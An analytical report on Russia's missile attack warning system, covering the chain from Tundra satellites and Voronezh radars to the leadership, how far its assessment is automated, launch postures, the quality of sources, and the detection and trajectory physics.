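# Automation and human judgment in Russia's missile attack warning system

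## Russia's missile warning system and how its claims can be checked

Russia's missile attack warning system, usually known by its Russian abbreviation, SPRN, detects ballistic missiles flying towards the country and reports them to its military and political leaders. It consists of satellites, large ground radars and the command centres that process their data. The Soviet Union put its first warning division on duty in February 1971, according to Izvestia's *Горизонт сбитий* (2026), and had the first stage of an integrated network in service by October 1976. After the Soviet collapse Russia lost radars on its neighbours' territory and, by early 2015, the last of its Soviet-designed warning satellites. It has since replaced much of both. According to Leonid Ryabikhin's *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), only the United States runs a system on the same scale (NC3 stands for nuclear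 command, control and communications).

### From the sensor to the president

When a missile is fired from a silo in the United States, the infrared sensor of a Tundra satellite detects the heat of its engine early in the flight. Tundra satellites follow stretched orbits that keep them high over the northern hemisphere for hours at a time. They transmit to a western ground station, Serpukhov-15, in Kaluga region south-west of Moscow, and an eastern one near Komsomolsk-on-Amur in the Far East. Computers at the station process the data, and the station sends the result to the main warning centre at Solnechnogorsk, outside Moscow. This description of the route comes from *Early warning*, a 2026 page on the website of Pavel Podvig, an independent researcher who has studied Russia's nuclear forces for decades. The evidence for the eastern station's role is weaker, because the space writer Bart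 Hendrickx, in *EKS* (2021), found documents indicating that workers had not finished adapting it to the new satellites.

Some minutes later the missile rises into the field of view of a ground radar. *Early warning* lists eleven modern Voronezh radars in service at eight sites, along with four radars of Soviet design. When the Soviet Union built the main centre at Solnechnogorsk, it laid dedicated communication lines between the centre and its radars, so the centre receives two independent kinds of evidence, heat and radio echoes.

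The warning system belongs to the Aerospace Forces, a branch of the armed forces directly under the General Staff, the military's central planning and command body. The best account of the steps between Solnechnogorsk and the General Staff describes the system in 1983. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) traces a satellite warning that year from Serpukhov-15 to the command post of the warning army, which added its own assessment, then to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, and from there to the General Staff. The Aerospace Forces have since replaced the Air Defence Forces in this chain. According to Ryabikhin, a National Defence Command and Control Centre with a separate nuclear section replaced the General Staff's old headquarters in December 2014. Nobody outside the system has shown whether all the Soviet steps in between remain.

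A duty officer at the General Staff's command centre then contacts the country's leaders over Kavkaz, a secure communication network. Podvig believes that the call has to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each has a Cheget, or "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal of Kazbek, the automated system that links the leadership to the strategic nuclear forces. If they agree, they use the terminals to send a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to send a launch order but is not itself a launch order.

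### Detection, assessment and alert

News reports tend to conflate detection, attack assessment and alerts, which are separate events along this route. Detection occurs when a sensor registers a physical signal, such as a bright infrared spot or a radar echo. Attack assessment is the judgment of whether the detected objects are an attack and, if so, how large it is and where it is aimed. An alert is a message that warns people or forces.

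Any part of the warning process can go wrong while the others work. In January 1995 a Russian radar correctly detected a large rocket rising from Norway, but the rocket was carrying a scientific experiment. The false alarm of September 1983 was an error in detection, since no missile had been launched. In 1978 a radar unit's training data set off an alert that reached the General Staff, although no sensor had detected anything.

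### What "automatic" means

A machine in this chain might do four things without a person's consent: calculate a launch point, trajectory or impact area from signals; classify the threat, for example as a "single target", "group of targets" or "massive launch"; forward the result to the next command centre; or give an order that changes what the nuclear forces do. An official who calls the system "automatic" could mean any of these, and the danger of an error depends heavily on which.

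Calculation and classification were already automatic in the Soviet system of 1983, where computers turned the satellite data into an assessment before an officer gave a judgment. It is less clear whether alarms were also forwarded automatically. Podvig writes that the warning army or the air defence command may have had to confirm an alarm before it reached the General Staff, or that some alarms, including "a massive launch", may have been sent immediately, with the human evaluation following. Ryabikhin states more definitely that the system transfers threat levels automatically, while the operator reports over a separate channel and can argue that the information is wrong and should go no further.

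Yet Ryabikhin also writes that the whole process "is impossible without human involvement". The two statements are compatible if the process can involve people without requiring their consent. An officer who can object to a message takes part in the process, but he can veto the message only if the system holds it for his decision. Ryabikhin does not date the rule, and he mentions it alongside a design decision about Oko, the Soviet-designed satellite system, so it may describe equipment that Russia has since retired.

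Podvig is firm that the national leadership must authorize the preliminary command, and that without it the forces cannot physically carry out a launch order in peacetime.

### Minutes, and what they are for

A ballistic missile takes 30 to 40 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, according to *СПРН России* (2026), an article in the Russian history magazine *Rodina*. The Soviet radars of around 1970 detected missiles 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres away, which left 10 to 15 minutes. In that time the Soviet Union would have had to process the data, report it up the chain, hold the leaders' conference, transmit an order and launch. Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) concludes that with so little time, assessment and decision have to be "almost automatic", which leaves little or no time for anyone to recognize a false alarm. Time pressure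 is thus both the main argument for automation and the main reason to fear it. Satellites give earlier notice than radars, but this relieves the pressure only if leaders are willing to act on satellite data alone. If they wait for radar to confirm, they have effectively only the time that radar gives them.

How much early warning matters depends on when a country plans to retaliate. Launch on warning means launching on sensor data alone, before any warhead has exploded. Launch under attack means waiting for the first explosions on the country's own territory and launching while the rest of the attack is still under way. Deep second strike means absorbing the attack and retaliating with whatever survives. Under launch on warning, a mistake by the sensors or by the people who interpret them can start a nuclear war. Podvig's *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006) examines this risk.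 Under launch under attack, leaders use the warning time to prepare a strike that they can still call off if nothing explodes. A country that relies on deep second strike needs early warning least, but its missiles and command system must be able to survive the attack.

Russian terms for launch options have confused many readers. Podvig's *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture?* (2019) draws on handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, who served with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s. It matches *vstrechnyy udar* with launch on warning, *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* with launch under attack and *otvetnyy udar* with retaliation after riding out the attack. Many writers nonetheless translate *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* as launch on warning. The commentator Viktor Litovkin told Izvestia that the system exists to let leaders organize an *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*. It is unclear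 from the printed quote whether he meant a launch before or after the first explosion. Vladimir Dvorkin (2015), a Russian specialist on strategic weapons, distinguishes only first strike, launch on warning and retaliation, with no separate category for launch under attack.

Experts also disagree about which posture Moscow adopted. According to *Strategic Command and Control*, an old, undated page from the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union built its command system around launch on warning and Russia kept that posture. Khromov held that the Soviet Union never relied on it. His testimony deserves more weight for the Soviet period, because he took part in the decisions and Podvig found nothing in surviving Soviet papers that contradicted him, but it cannot establish Russia's current posture. Asked in 2019 whether Russia had a launch-on-warning option, Podvig answered, "we don't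 really know". Since 2020, Russia's nuclear doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch among the conditions for nuclear use.

### What Russia has modernized since 2015

The main known changes are in the sensors and computers. The Moscow Times' *Russia to Revamp Missile Warning System With Space-Based EKS Satellites* (2014) reported that the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced a new space system, EKS, in October 2014, made up of new satellites and modernized command centres. The first Tundra satellite followed in November 2015. Three more radars began combat duty in December 2017, engineers refitted Serpukhov-15 for the new satellites, and the updated warning system and its command centre passed state trials in 2020, according to their chief designer. Nothing comparable has become public about the rules for which officer must confirm what. Podvig infers that the basic procedure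 has stayed the same, because the geography that shaped it has not changed.

### Four grades of evidence

Podvig describes the documentary record of Soviet nuclear accidents as "virtually nonexistent", so historians rely on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. The modern system is, if anything, more closed. Claims about it fall into four grades, and the grade of a given claim matters a great deal.

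**Official or manufacturer's claims.** Sergei Boev, the system's general designer, told Rodina that new algorithms determine the launch sites, the direction of the strike and the degree of threat within seconds. His account is decent evidence that the designers set out to automate calculation and classification, but poor evidence of performance, because he gives no error rate and describes no test, and Rodina notes that the make-up and capabilities of the satellite fleet and the command centre are secret. Official statements can also be true but incomplete. *俄国防部：空天军已建成全球太空及导弹危险方向监控系统* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports the defence ministry's announcement on 4 October 2026 that the Space Forces operate an effective orbital and radar watch on the directions from which missiles might come, but does not include a count of working satellites.

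**Documents and images that anyone can inspect.** Satellite photographs on Google Earth show two ground stations at Serpukhov-15, about a kilometre apart, with domes over their antennas. Any reader can check this, even if Moscow denies it. But the photographs cannot show whether the software inside waits for an officer's decision. Patents, contracts and company reports are the same grade of evidence, but they establish only what somebody designed or ordered, which may differ from what the military operates.

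Insiders' memoirs and interviews can provide details that outsiders could not. For example, Khromov wrote in the margins of Podvig's copy of a reference book that a leader could order launch under attack only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. But he died in 2007, eight years before the first Tundra satellite was launched, so his notes can't describe how those satellites operate.

In late December 2025 Podvig judged from orbital data that five of the six Tundra satellites had stopped working, according to Verkkouutiset's *Venäjän ydinohjusten varoitusjärjestelmä kiertoradalla ei enää toimi*, a Finnish news report. Operators must correct these satellites' orbits from time to time, and corrections that were due had not happened. On 1 January 2026 he published a post headed "Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet", which appears in his website's *Blog archive*, and *Early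 warning* now lists four as possibly operational. His inference was reasonable, but he revised it within days. His longer-range prediction in 2002, that Russia would probably never be able to rebuild its warning system, held up less well.

### Who the sources are

Podvig has never worked inside the system. He was at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 2002 and now runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project. His strengths are his long access to people like Khromov and his habit of saying whose account each statement relies on. Much of what English-language readers know about the chain comes through him, so two articles that agree may both be repeating him.

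Much of Podvig's account of the launch procedure comes from a 2003 book on nuclear command and control by Valery Yarynich, a colonel who has since died. A reader who worked with Yarynich commented under Ryabikhin's essay that Yarynich had served on the General Staff and helped design the Soviet command system. He could have known the launch rules first-hand until his service ended, but he is a weaker authority on how warning computers sort their data.

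Hendrickx works from outside the system, using patents, court and contract documents, and the annual reports of Russian firms. From these he can often tell which company built a component and when it signed the contract, but they contain little about what officers do with the system's output. He is inferring when he writes that Tundra satellites "should" have the computing power to process data on board.

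Ryabikhin served in the Soviet Air Force and later held research posts in Moscow. His essay contains the most explicit description in English of automatic forwarding, but he cites no document for it, and his published biography mentions no service in the warning army. He is best treated as a well-placed writer who does not name his informants.

Soviet commanders and designers saw the system most closely and knew about failures that no ministry would have announced. Yury Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defence forces, published his recollections in a military history journal in 1993, and N. G. Zavaliy published a history of the field in 2003. But they had reputations to protect, and they wrote years afterwards about equipment that Russia has largely replaced.

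Analysts can check claims by comparing sources, as Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) routinely do in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* with state data, media reports and commercial satellite images. They warn that Russia has cut off access to several websites that analysts used before the invasion of Ukraine, and that reports citing each other can make one estimate look like a consensus.

One repeated claim about the warning system comes from an unnamed source in the defence ministry, who told the newspaper Kommersant in 2015 that satellites detect a launch only about a minute before radars do. Ryabikhin gives the same figure in 2019 without attribution, a few lines after citing Kommersant on another point, and Verkkouutiset repeats the Kommersant version in its report on the failing satellites. RussianSpaceWeb, a site on Russian spaceflight, also writes of "a precious minute or so",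 but there the minute is the time Russia saves if satellites can track a missile without help from radar. No single figure can be right for every launch. Hendrickx points out that satellites add little warning time against a submarine firing from the Atlantic, whereas a missile from the American interior has to fly for some minutes before any Russian radar can detect it.

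## How Tundra satellites turn a rocket plume into a launch report

A missile is not hard to detect from orbit while its engine is burning. In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, Podvig (1994) states that the exhaust plume emits most strongly at infrared wavelengths near 2.7 and 4.5 microns, and calculates that a detector does not need to be very sensitive to register it. Distinguishing the plume from the background is harder, because by day the detector also receives sunlight reflected from clouds, ice and sea. A computer has to pick out the moving plume from this bright, changing scene.

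Patents, contracts and technical papers describe Tundra's camera, its cooling and, more vaguely, its link to the ground. Russian companies have published almost nothing about the software for the steps in between, where a computer discards the background and follows a moving source, so any account of those steps has to rely on general physics and the example of Oko.

### How Oko avoided the background

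Oko's designers placed its satellites so that a missile rising from the American interior would appear just beyond the edge of the Earth's disc, with cold space behind it. Imagine a line from the satellite through the missile and onwards. If the line runs into cloud, the plume has a bright background, and if it passes over the cloud tops, the background is black. In the limiting case the line just grazes the cloud tops. That fixes the greatest angle α at which the satellite can stand above the horizon, measured from the missile:

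cos α = (R + h_cloud) / (R + h_burnout)

R is the Earth's radius (6,378 kilometres), h_cloud is the height of the cloud tops, and h_burnout is the height at which the engine stops. With clouds at 10 kilometres and burnout at 200, the angle is about 14 degrees. Podvig gives a range of 12 to 15 degrees.

This made the detector simple, because all the launches that mattered appeared in a strip of the view about a tenth of a degree deep, which one row of detector elements could cover. But the satellites could not detect short-range missiles, which burn out too low. They also provided very little information about a missile's launch point or heading, both of which are needed to work out its target.

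Sunlight still interfered with this method. The satellites looked westward across the United States, and at sunset the sun could shine straight into the telescope. Podvig estimated that this could cut a satellite's useful watch from about eight hours to three or less, though only for the one or two satellites that reached their high point at that time of day. Reflected sunlight also reached the detectors. Podvig attributes the false alarm of September 1983 to software that could not handle the sun's reflections, while Hendrickx blames the light of the setting sun itself.

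The system's designers put several satellites in view of the same missile fields, so that sunlight was unlikely to blind all of them at once. Podvig assumed that each satellite also carried at least three detectors for different parts of the spectrum, because a reflection that looks like a plume at one wavelength may not look like one at another.

### Tundra's camera

Tundra satellites apparently look straight down. The best evidence is their orbit, which anyone with tracking data can check. Hendrickx places its western high point roughly over Greenland, farther west than Oko's, and from there a missile launched from North America or the Atlantic appears against the Earth. Igor Ozar, head of the manufacturer Energia, told the state news agency TASS in August 2020 that the satellites monitor launch areas on land and at sea, which Oko's geometry did not allow. The defence ministry says the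 satellites have also registered many Russian launches.

Looking down is harder for any country's satellites because each detector element also receives light from the patch of Earth behind the missile. If each element covers a smaller patch, it receives less background light, while the signal from the plume stays the same. Halving the width of the patch cuts the background to a quarter. Podvig therefore argued that a look-down satellite needs small, sensitive elements and sophisticated signal processing. Observing near 2.7 microns also helps, because water vapour low in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sunlight at that wavelength before it can return to space. High clouds lie above most of the vapour, however, so they can still reflect sunlight brightly.

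Hendrickx traced the camera through one document on EKS, which mentions a system called Irtysh-E with a "wide-angle channel" and a "narrow-angle channel". He considers it almost certain that this is a modified Irtysh, an infrared telescope that a Soviet television institute conceived in the 1980s for the generation of satellites after Oko. Those satellites flew without it and carried only scanning sensors, which sweep across the scene. Irtysh is a staring sensor, which views its whole field at once and delivers a series of pictures, as a video camera does. Presumably the wide channel watches a large region and the narrow one examines anything suspicious more closely. It is unknown whether the two work at the same time, or whether software or an operator points the narrow one.

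The light falls on a vidicon, a vacuum tube used in television cameras before solid-state chips. It forms an image on a light-sensitive plate as a pattern of electric charge, which an electron beam reads line by line. Cooling the plate reduces the heat noise that would otherwise hide a faint infrared signal. According to the institute that makes the tubes, they detect wavelengths up to 3 microns, so they can register the plume's 2.7-micron peak but not the one at 4.5. If Irtysh-E is Tundra's only launch-detection instrument, the satellites can't compare those two bands to filter out reflections, as Oko probably could.

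A 2016 patent, which Hendrickx matches to Tundra, describes the cooling system. Two coolers work in turn, and only while the camera is off, because their vibration would blur the picture. Each should last 10,000 hours, and together they should serve the payload for seven to ten years, so they would run about a quarter to a third of the time. That schedule suits an orbit with two high points a day, if the satellite observes from only one of them.

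An unnamed defence-industry source told TASS in 2020 that the satellites carry "next-generation infrared surveillance devices". Hendrickx's documents suggest otherwise. Engineers at Kometa, the company in charge of EKS, wrote in 2016 that work on infrared vidicons for detection from space had stopped because the tubes had too few pixels, were not sensitive enough and did not meet current requirements for reliability, mass and size. A 2001 dissertation had defended them as cheaper, more resistant to radiation and still better than solid-state sensors. Kometa seems to have considered the technology a dead end by the time the first Tundra flew.

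None of this proves that Tundra fails against a sunlit Earth, and Hendrickx (2021) thought it impossible to tell. But in his lecture slides *A Route to Armageddon*, Theodore Postol of MIT attributes "severe technical shortfalls" to Russia's space-based sensors (Postol, 2022). The defence ministry says that the system matches its American counterpart, SBIRS. There are no public measurements of how often Tundra mistakes a cloud for a missile, or a missile for a cloud.

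### From a bright spot to a track

No source describes Tundra's algorithm, but any staring sensor faces the same task. The computer first lines up successive pictures, because the satellite's motion makes the whole Earth seem to shift, and then discards whatever stays the same. It looks for a spot that is brighter than some threshold, persists from one picture to the next, and moves as a climbing missile would. The bright edge of a cloud usually fails the last test, but a reflection is harder to rule out because it can slide across the cloud tops as the satellite moves.

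The faster the camera takes pictures, the more evidence the computer can gather before it has to report. Tundra's picture rate is not public, but in 2016 Kometa's engineers described a scanner, apparently for later EKS satellites in geostationary orbit, that would cover the Earth's disc in 4.2 seconds. At that rate, it could scan a solid-fuel intercontinental missile about forty times during the missile's burn of about three minutes.

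The most consequential automatic decision on the satellite side of the system is the detection threshold, which designers set years before any alarm. Raising it suppresses false alarms, including those from reflections, but risks missing a real launch with a dim plume. Forden, Podvig and Postol wrote in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that both the American and the Russian satellites of the time were intended to have low false-alarm rates. Podvig concluded in 2002 that Russia's system as a whole could detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect single launches. Nobody has shown whether Tundra's designers favored a low or a high threshold.

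Once the computer has a track, it can estimate the launch point, and it can do this better than with Oko because Tundra satellites look down. A single satellite measures the plume's direction but not its distance, which hardly matters early in the flight. If the satellite is 45 degrees above the missile's horizon and first detects the plume at a height of 10 kilometres, the line of sight reaches the ground about 10 kilometres from the spot beneath the missile. That is precise enough to tell one missile field from another. By the time the missile is 200 kilometres up, the uncertainty has grown to 200 kilometres, unless the computer assumes how fast that type of missile climbs. Two satellites in different places can locate the missile without that assumption, because their lines of sight cross at it.

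### How much happens on board

The satellites send their data to Serpukhov-15 in real time. Podvig wrote that the Oko satellites transmitted images from their telescopes and the ground station processed them. Smaller telescopes on each satellite, which probably gave a wide view of the Earth in infrared and visible light, served the operators as an auxiliary channel. An officer who doubted the computer therefore had some chance of looking at the scene himself.

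Hendrickx infers that Tundra satellites do much of this work in orbit, and the developer, Kometa, offers some support. RussianSpaceWeb's *Kupol (EKS/Tundra) satellite* cites Kometa as saying that the satellite does much of the processing once done on the ground. But Kometa was describing its own product, and no figure or technical paper shows which steps moved to the satellite. A 2007 contract with NPO Impuls, which builds command systems for the missile forces, covers equipment aboard the satellite, including at least one computer. Some of the contract work seems to concern protecting the radio link, and EKS also has a communications role, so this does not show that the computer processes images.

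There is also evidence that much of the work is still done on the ground. *Early warning* places the processing at the ground stations, and RussianSpaceWeb's *Design and operation of the EKS Kupol system* reports that Shoigu promised automated processing of the satellites' tracking information at the new command post. The two accounts fit together if the satellite finds candidate spots and the ground computers turn them into launch reports, but they would also fit if the satellite only cleaned up the images.

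If the satellite transmits only the spots that its software has accepted, officers at Serpukhov-15 cannot go back to the picture and see that a "missile" is at the edge of a sunlit cloud. They could judge whether the report makes sense, but they could not check the detection. Kometa also said that the satellite can send large volumes of data over protected channels, and a short list of spots would not need much capacity. This suggests that images still reach the ground, but is far from proving it. The footage the ministry showed in February 2021 does not settle the question either, since the control-centre screens displayed a satellite's ground track and a diagram of the constellation.

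### After the engine stops

The boldest claim about Tundra came in June 2020, when the same unnamed source said in TASS's *Russia sets up basic missile attack early warning satellite grouping* that the satellites could follow missiles' trajectories and "predict the areas of the fall of their warheads in the automatic mode". Six months earlier, the General Staff had shown foreign military attachés documents describing Kupol as a system that detects launches and tracks missiles to their landing site, according to The Express Tribune's *Russia lifts veil on space-based missile attack warning system*, which relied on photographs on the ministry's website.

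The claim that Tundra satellites track a missile to its landing site is not credible if taken literally, given the camera that Hendrickx identified. When the last engine burns out, the plume disappears and leaves a small object near room temperature. It radiates most strongly near 10 microns, but the camera's tube detects nothing beyond 3 microns, so the satellite has almost nothing to track for the remaining 25 minutes or so of flight. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the satellite's known design seems to confirm the tracking claim, but the site describes the main sensor as a scanner, which conflicts with Hendrickx's better-documented account.

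Prediction is another matter. After burnout a warhead coasts under gravity, so a computer that knew its position, speed and direction at that moment could calculate where it would land. The trouble is how accurate those numbers have to be. A standard formula gives the greatest range for a given burnout speed, if one ignores the air and the height of burnout:

sin(φ/2) = Q / (2 − Q)

Here φ is the angle that the flight covers around the Earth, and Q is the square of the ratio of the burnout speed to the speed of a low circular orbit. A 10,000-kilometre flight requires a burnout speed of about 7.2 kilometres per second. One per cent more speed carries the warhead more than 400 kilometres farther. A one-degree error in heading moves the impact point about 110 kilometres sideways.

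A single satellite has to infer a missile's speed partly from assumptions about its height, and could plausibly estimate it to within one or two per cent. That would be enough to distinguish an attack on European Russia from one on Siberia, but not an attack on Moscow from one on a missile base 200 kilometres away. Automating the calculation would not change the error. The source's word "areas" may therefore be accurate if the areas are very large.

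If a missile carries several warheads, a sensor that observes only the boost cannot determine their separate targets, because the missile releases them one after another, on slightly different paths, after its main engines stop. The plume also does not show whether a warhead is nuclear.

After detecting a launch, a Tundra satellite could also detect the nuclear explosion. Its secondary instrument, Balka, uses the same light detectors as the payloads that look for nuclear detonations on Russia's Glonass navigation satellites, so Hendrickx infers that it has the same job. A 2013 paper outlined an EKS instrument that would let a single satellite fix the coordinates of a blast to high accuracy. If Russia's leaders do mean to wait for the first explosions before launching, Balka could matter to them as much as the camera.

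### One satellite at a time

Detecting a launch this way requires a working satellite in the right place. Zak's *Russia begins reviving its early-warning satellite system* dates the six Tundra launches between November 2015 and November 2022. There have been no launches since. The first two satellites, Cosmos-2510 and Cosmos-2518, have clearly drifted off station, so only the status of the other four is in dispute.

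Podvig based his pessimistic reading of 28 December, in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, on the number of orbits each satellite completes per day, which changes abruptly when controllers correct the orbit. Cosmos-2541 had last made such a correction in March 2025 and Cosmos-2563 in July. Only Cosmos-2552 showed no clear sign of failure, though it seemed to have missed a correction due in November.

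Four days later he set out the objections in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026). The method had worked very well for Oko, whose satellites had to hold their stations precisely to see missiles against the dark background of space, but a satellite that looks down does not need to hold its station so precisely. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell pointed out that the high points of the four satellites' orbits had hardly moved. Scott Tilley, who monitors satellites' radio signals, noticed that all four had begun to shift westward at about the same time, around September 2025. Four satellites rarely fail together, so he suspected a planned move. The satellites were also still transmitting and showed no sign of tumbling.

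Tilley proposes, according to RussianSpaceWeb, that controllers have switched from chemical thrusters to weak electric engines to save fuel. The engines Hendrickx lists for Tundra produce 83 millinewtons of thrust, roughly the weight of a nine-gram object. Used over days or weeks, such an engine would change the number of orbits per day gradually, without the sharp steps Podvig was looking for. This hypothesis is the better reading because it explains both the missing corrections and the shared drift. Podvig called the arguments "fairly convincing" but still thought the satellites' ground tracks did not look healthy.

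He expected the situation to become clear within a few months, but his *Blog archive* has no later post on the satellites. The question will soon become more pressing as the satellites age. Hendrickx gives them a design life of at least seven and a half years, which Cosmos-2541 reaches in the spring of 2027.

Four satellites, the optimistic count, are the minimum needed to keep one watching North America at all times from 12-hour orbits. Their coverage of the Pacific is doubtful. According to *Early warning*, four satellites can continuously cover all potential launch areas, but Hendrickx judged in 2021 that the Pacific was probably uncovered because the eastern ground station was not ready. Podvig thinks reliable detection would probably take ten satellites, including some in geostationary orbit. He wrote that when Oko was also down to four satellites, around 2000, its continuous coverage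 by one satellite at a time was probably rather poor.

For much of the day, the automatic assessment has only one Tundra satellite's view of a launch. A plume radiates in all directions, so two satellites far apart would both detect it, and their lines of sight would cross at a plausible height. A reflection depends on the exact angle between the sun, the cloud and the satellite, so from another position it is usually absent or appears somewhere else. With two views, the software can therefore reject most reflections by geometry and calculate the missile's height and speed without assuming them. With one, it can only compare new images with earlier ones from the same satellite, which may contain the same reflection. The next independent evidence comes from a ground radar several minutes later.

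## How Voronezh radars turn echoes into a predicted impact point

A radar measures distance, which a single satellite cannot do. It sends a pulse of radio waves and times the echo. The round trip takes 20 milliseconds for an object 3,000 kilometres away. The direction of the beam gives the object's bearing and elevation, and the change in the echo's frequency gives its speed towards the radar. According to Podvig, radars were valued in the 1972 design for the Soviet warning system partly because more accurate trajectories allow a better estimate of an attack's scale.

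Russia has not published Voronezh's software, but the general method is public. S. Z. Kuzmin's *Основы проектирования систем цифровой обработки радиолокационной информации* (1986), a Soviet textbook, covers the design of signal-processing algorithms for automated radars. Information about the older Dnepr and Daryal radars provides some of the remaining details.

### The beam and its reach

All these radars are phased arrays, which are flat, fixed antennas that steer the beam electronically. Dnepr, designed in the 1960s, could steer its beam only sideways, across 30 degrees for each antenna face, so a missile had to fly through the beam to be detected. Daryal, which entered service in 1984, had a transmitter and a receiver up to 1.5 kilometres apart and covered about 110 degrees.

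| Radar | Antenna | Wavelength | Power consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dnepr | faces of 200 × 20 m | 1.5–2 m | 2 MW |
| Daryal | transmitter 30 × 40 m, receiver 80 × 80 m | 1.5–2 m | 50 MW |
| Voronezh, from early photographs | about 10 × 30 m | metre band | 0.7 MW |

The Voronezh figures come from Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), where Podvig measured the antenna from readers' photographs and took the power figures from Kommersant. He estimated that the new radar's potential, a measure that combines transmitted power with antenna size, was about one-fortieth of Daryal's, though he was guessing at the transmitted power. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a radar with one-fortieth the potential detects the same object at about two-fifths of the range.

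The claimed ranges are much longer. Altair's *Stacje Woroneż tworzą nowy system* (2007), a Polish report on President Putin's visit to the first Voronezh at Lekhtusi, near St Petersburg, gives 4,500 kilometres, with a possible extension to 6,000. CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives 6,000 without qualification. A larger antenna could account for the difference between Altair's two figures. Podvig thought it would be fairly easy to enlarge the antenna to 30 by 30 metres, which would triple its area and, at the same power, raise the search range by about a third, from 4,500 to 5,900 kilometres.

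A radar cannot detect an ordinary intercontinental missile 6,000 kilometres away because the Earth is in the way. At that distance, anything lower than about 2,400 kilometres is below the horizon. A missile on an efficient 10,000-kilometre path climbs to only about 1,500 kilometres, so it cannot rise above the horizon until it is within roughly 4,700 kilometres of the radar. A 6,000-kilometre range would help with satellites and with missiles on unusually high paths.

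Altair also reported that Voronezh can track cruise missiles. This is not credible at long range for the usual low-flying kind, because a missile 50 metres above flat ground is below the radar's horizon beyond about 50 kilometres.

### Where to set the threshold

As with the satellites, the computer uses a threshold, here to decide which peaks in the receiver's constant noise to treat as echoes. If T is the threshold divided by the average noise power, the chance that noise alone crosses it in any one cell of the search area is

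P_f = e^(−T)

The chance of catching a real echo depends on S, the ratio of the echo's average power to the noise. For an object whose echo varies from one look to the next, as a tumbling object's does, a standard result is

P_d = P_f^(1/(1 + S))

If a radar checks 100,000 cells a second and P_f is one in a million, noise produces a false spot every ten seconds, and the radar detects an echo 20 times stronger than the noise on 52 per cent of its looks. Raising the threshold by a third cuts false spots to one every 17 minutes and lowers the chance of detecting that echo to 42 per cent. For an echo only five times stronger than the noise, the chance falls from 10 per cent to less than 5. A higher threshold therefore reduces the chance of detecting small, distant objects proportionally more than large or nearby ones.

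To ease this trade-off, designers can have the computer work out from a first spot where a coasting object could be at the next look, and start a track only if further spots appear there. Random noise seldom lines up like this, so the threshold can be lower. This adds a few seconds' delay and a second setting, the rule for joining spots. If that rule is too loose, the computer joins unrelated spots into a false track, and if it is too strict, the computer drops a warhead whose echo fades for a couple of looks.

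The settings of Voronezh radars are secret. Podvig attributes the Soviet system's weakness against single launches partly to its practical requirements, which covered only attacks large enough to threaten the country's ability to retaliate. Such a requirement would favour a high detection threshold, because a radar with only a modest chance of detecting each warhead would still track many of them in an attack with hundreds. It is not known whether Russia still uses this requirement.

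### From a track to an impact point

Three numbers for position and three for velocity define the path of a coasting warhead. The computer calculates the path that passes closest to all the measured points and corrects it with each new echo.

It can then tell a missile from a satellite by the object's energy per kilogram:

E = v²/2 − μ/r

Here v is the speed, r the distance from the Earth's centre, and μ the strength of the Earth's gravity, 398,600 km³/s². E determines the size of the ellipse, and *Anti satellite Engagement Vulnerability* uses the same calculation to model missiles aimed at satellites. Unlike a satellite's ellipse, which stays above the atmosphere, a missile's ellipse passes through the Earth, and the predicted impact point is where it meets the ground.

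How far the missile flies depends on its speed, height and angle of climb at burnout:

cos(Ψ/2) = (1 − Q cos²γ) / √(1 + Q(Q − 2) cos²γ), where Q = v²r/μ

In this formula, v and r are the values at burnout, and γ is the angle of climb above the horizontal. Ψ is the angle at the Earth's centre between the burnout point and the point where the missile falls back to the same height. Multiplying Ψ in radians by the Earth's radius gives the distance over the ground between those points. The final fall to the surface adds a few hundred kilometres. At the best angle of climb, the formula reduces to the simpler one for a satellite's prediction.

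A missile that burns out 200 kilometres up, at 7.080 kilometres per second and 22.5 degrees above the horizontal, travels 89.7 degrees around the Earth, or about 9,990 kilometres. At 7.081 kilometres per second it flies 6.1 kilometres farther, so an error of one metre per second in the speed estimate, or one part in 7,000, moves the predicted impact point by about 6 kilometres.

The angle of climb matters much less here, because 22.5 degrees is almost exactly the angle that gives the greatest range. A one-degree error shifts the impact point by about 6 kilometres, compared with about 80 kilometres on a steeper path of 30 degrees.

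The formula treats the Earth as a smooth, airless sphere that does not rotate, so a real prediction needs corrections. The computer can correct exactly for the Earth's rotation, which carries Moscow about 470 kilometres east in half an hour. Irregular gravity and air resistance are harder to correct for. Arthur and Kemp (2025), in *Emerging Accuracy of Ballistic Missile Guidance Systems*, simulate both, along with instrument errors, to find how much each contributes to a missile's miss distance. Correcting for rotation, gravity and air resistance changes the predicted impact point but hardly affects how sensitive it is to error. For that reason, *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System*, an American study of an early intercontinental missile, used a spherical Earth and an airless re-entry to compute the effects of small errors.

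### Silos or a city

Kozelsk, a Russian missile base, is about 220 kilometres from Moscow. An error of 10 metres per second in a missile's burnout speed shifts the predicted impact point by 60 kilometres, which is small enough to tell whether the missile is heading for Kozelsk or Moscow, but an error of 40 metres per second shifts it by about 245 kilometres, which is too much. The silos at Tatishchevo are only a few tens of kilometres from the city of Saratov, so even an error of 10 metres per second is too large there.

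The later a radar measures a warhead, the less an error in measured speed shifts the predicted impact point, because less of the flight remains. With ten minutes to go, an error of one metre per second in horizontal speed shifts the point by about 0.6 kilometres, and the same error in vertical speed shifts it by about 1.5 kilometres.

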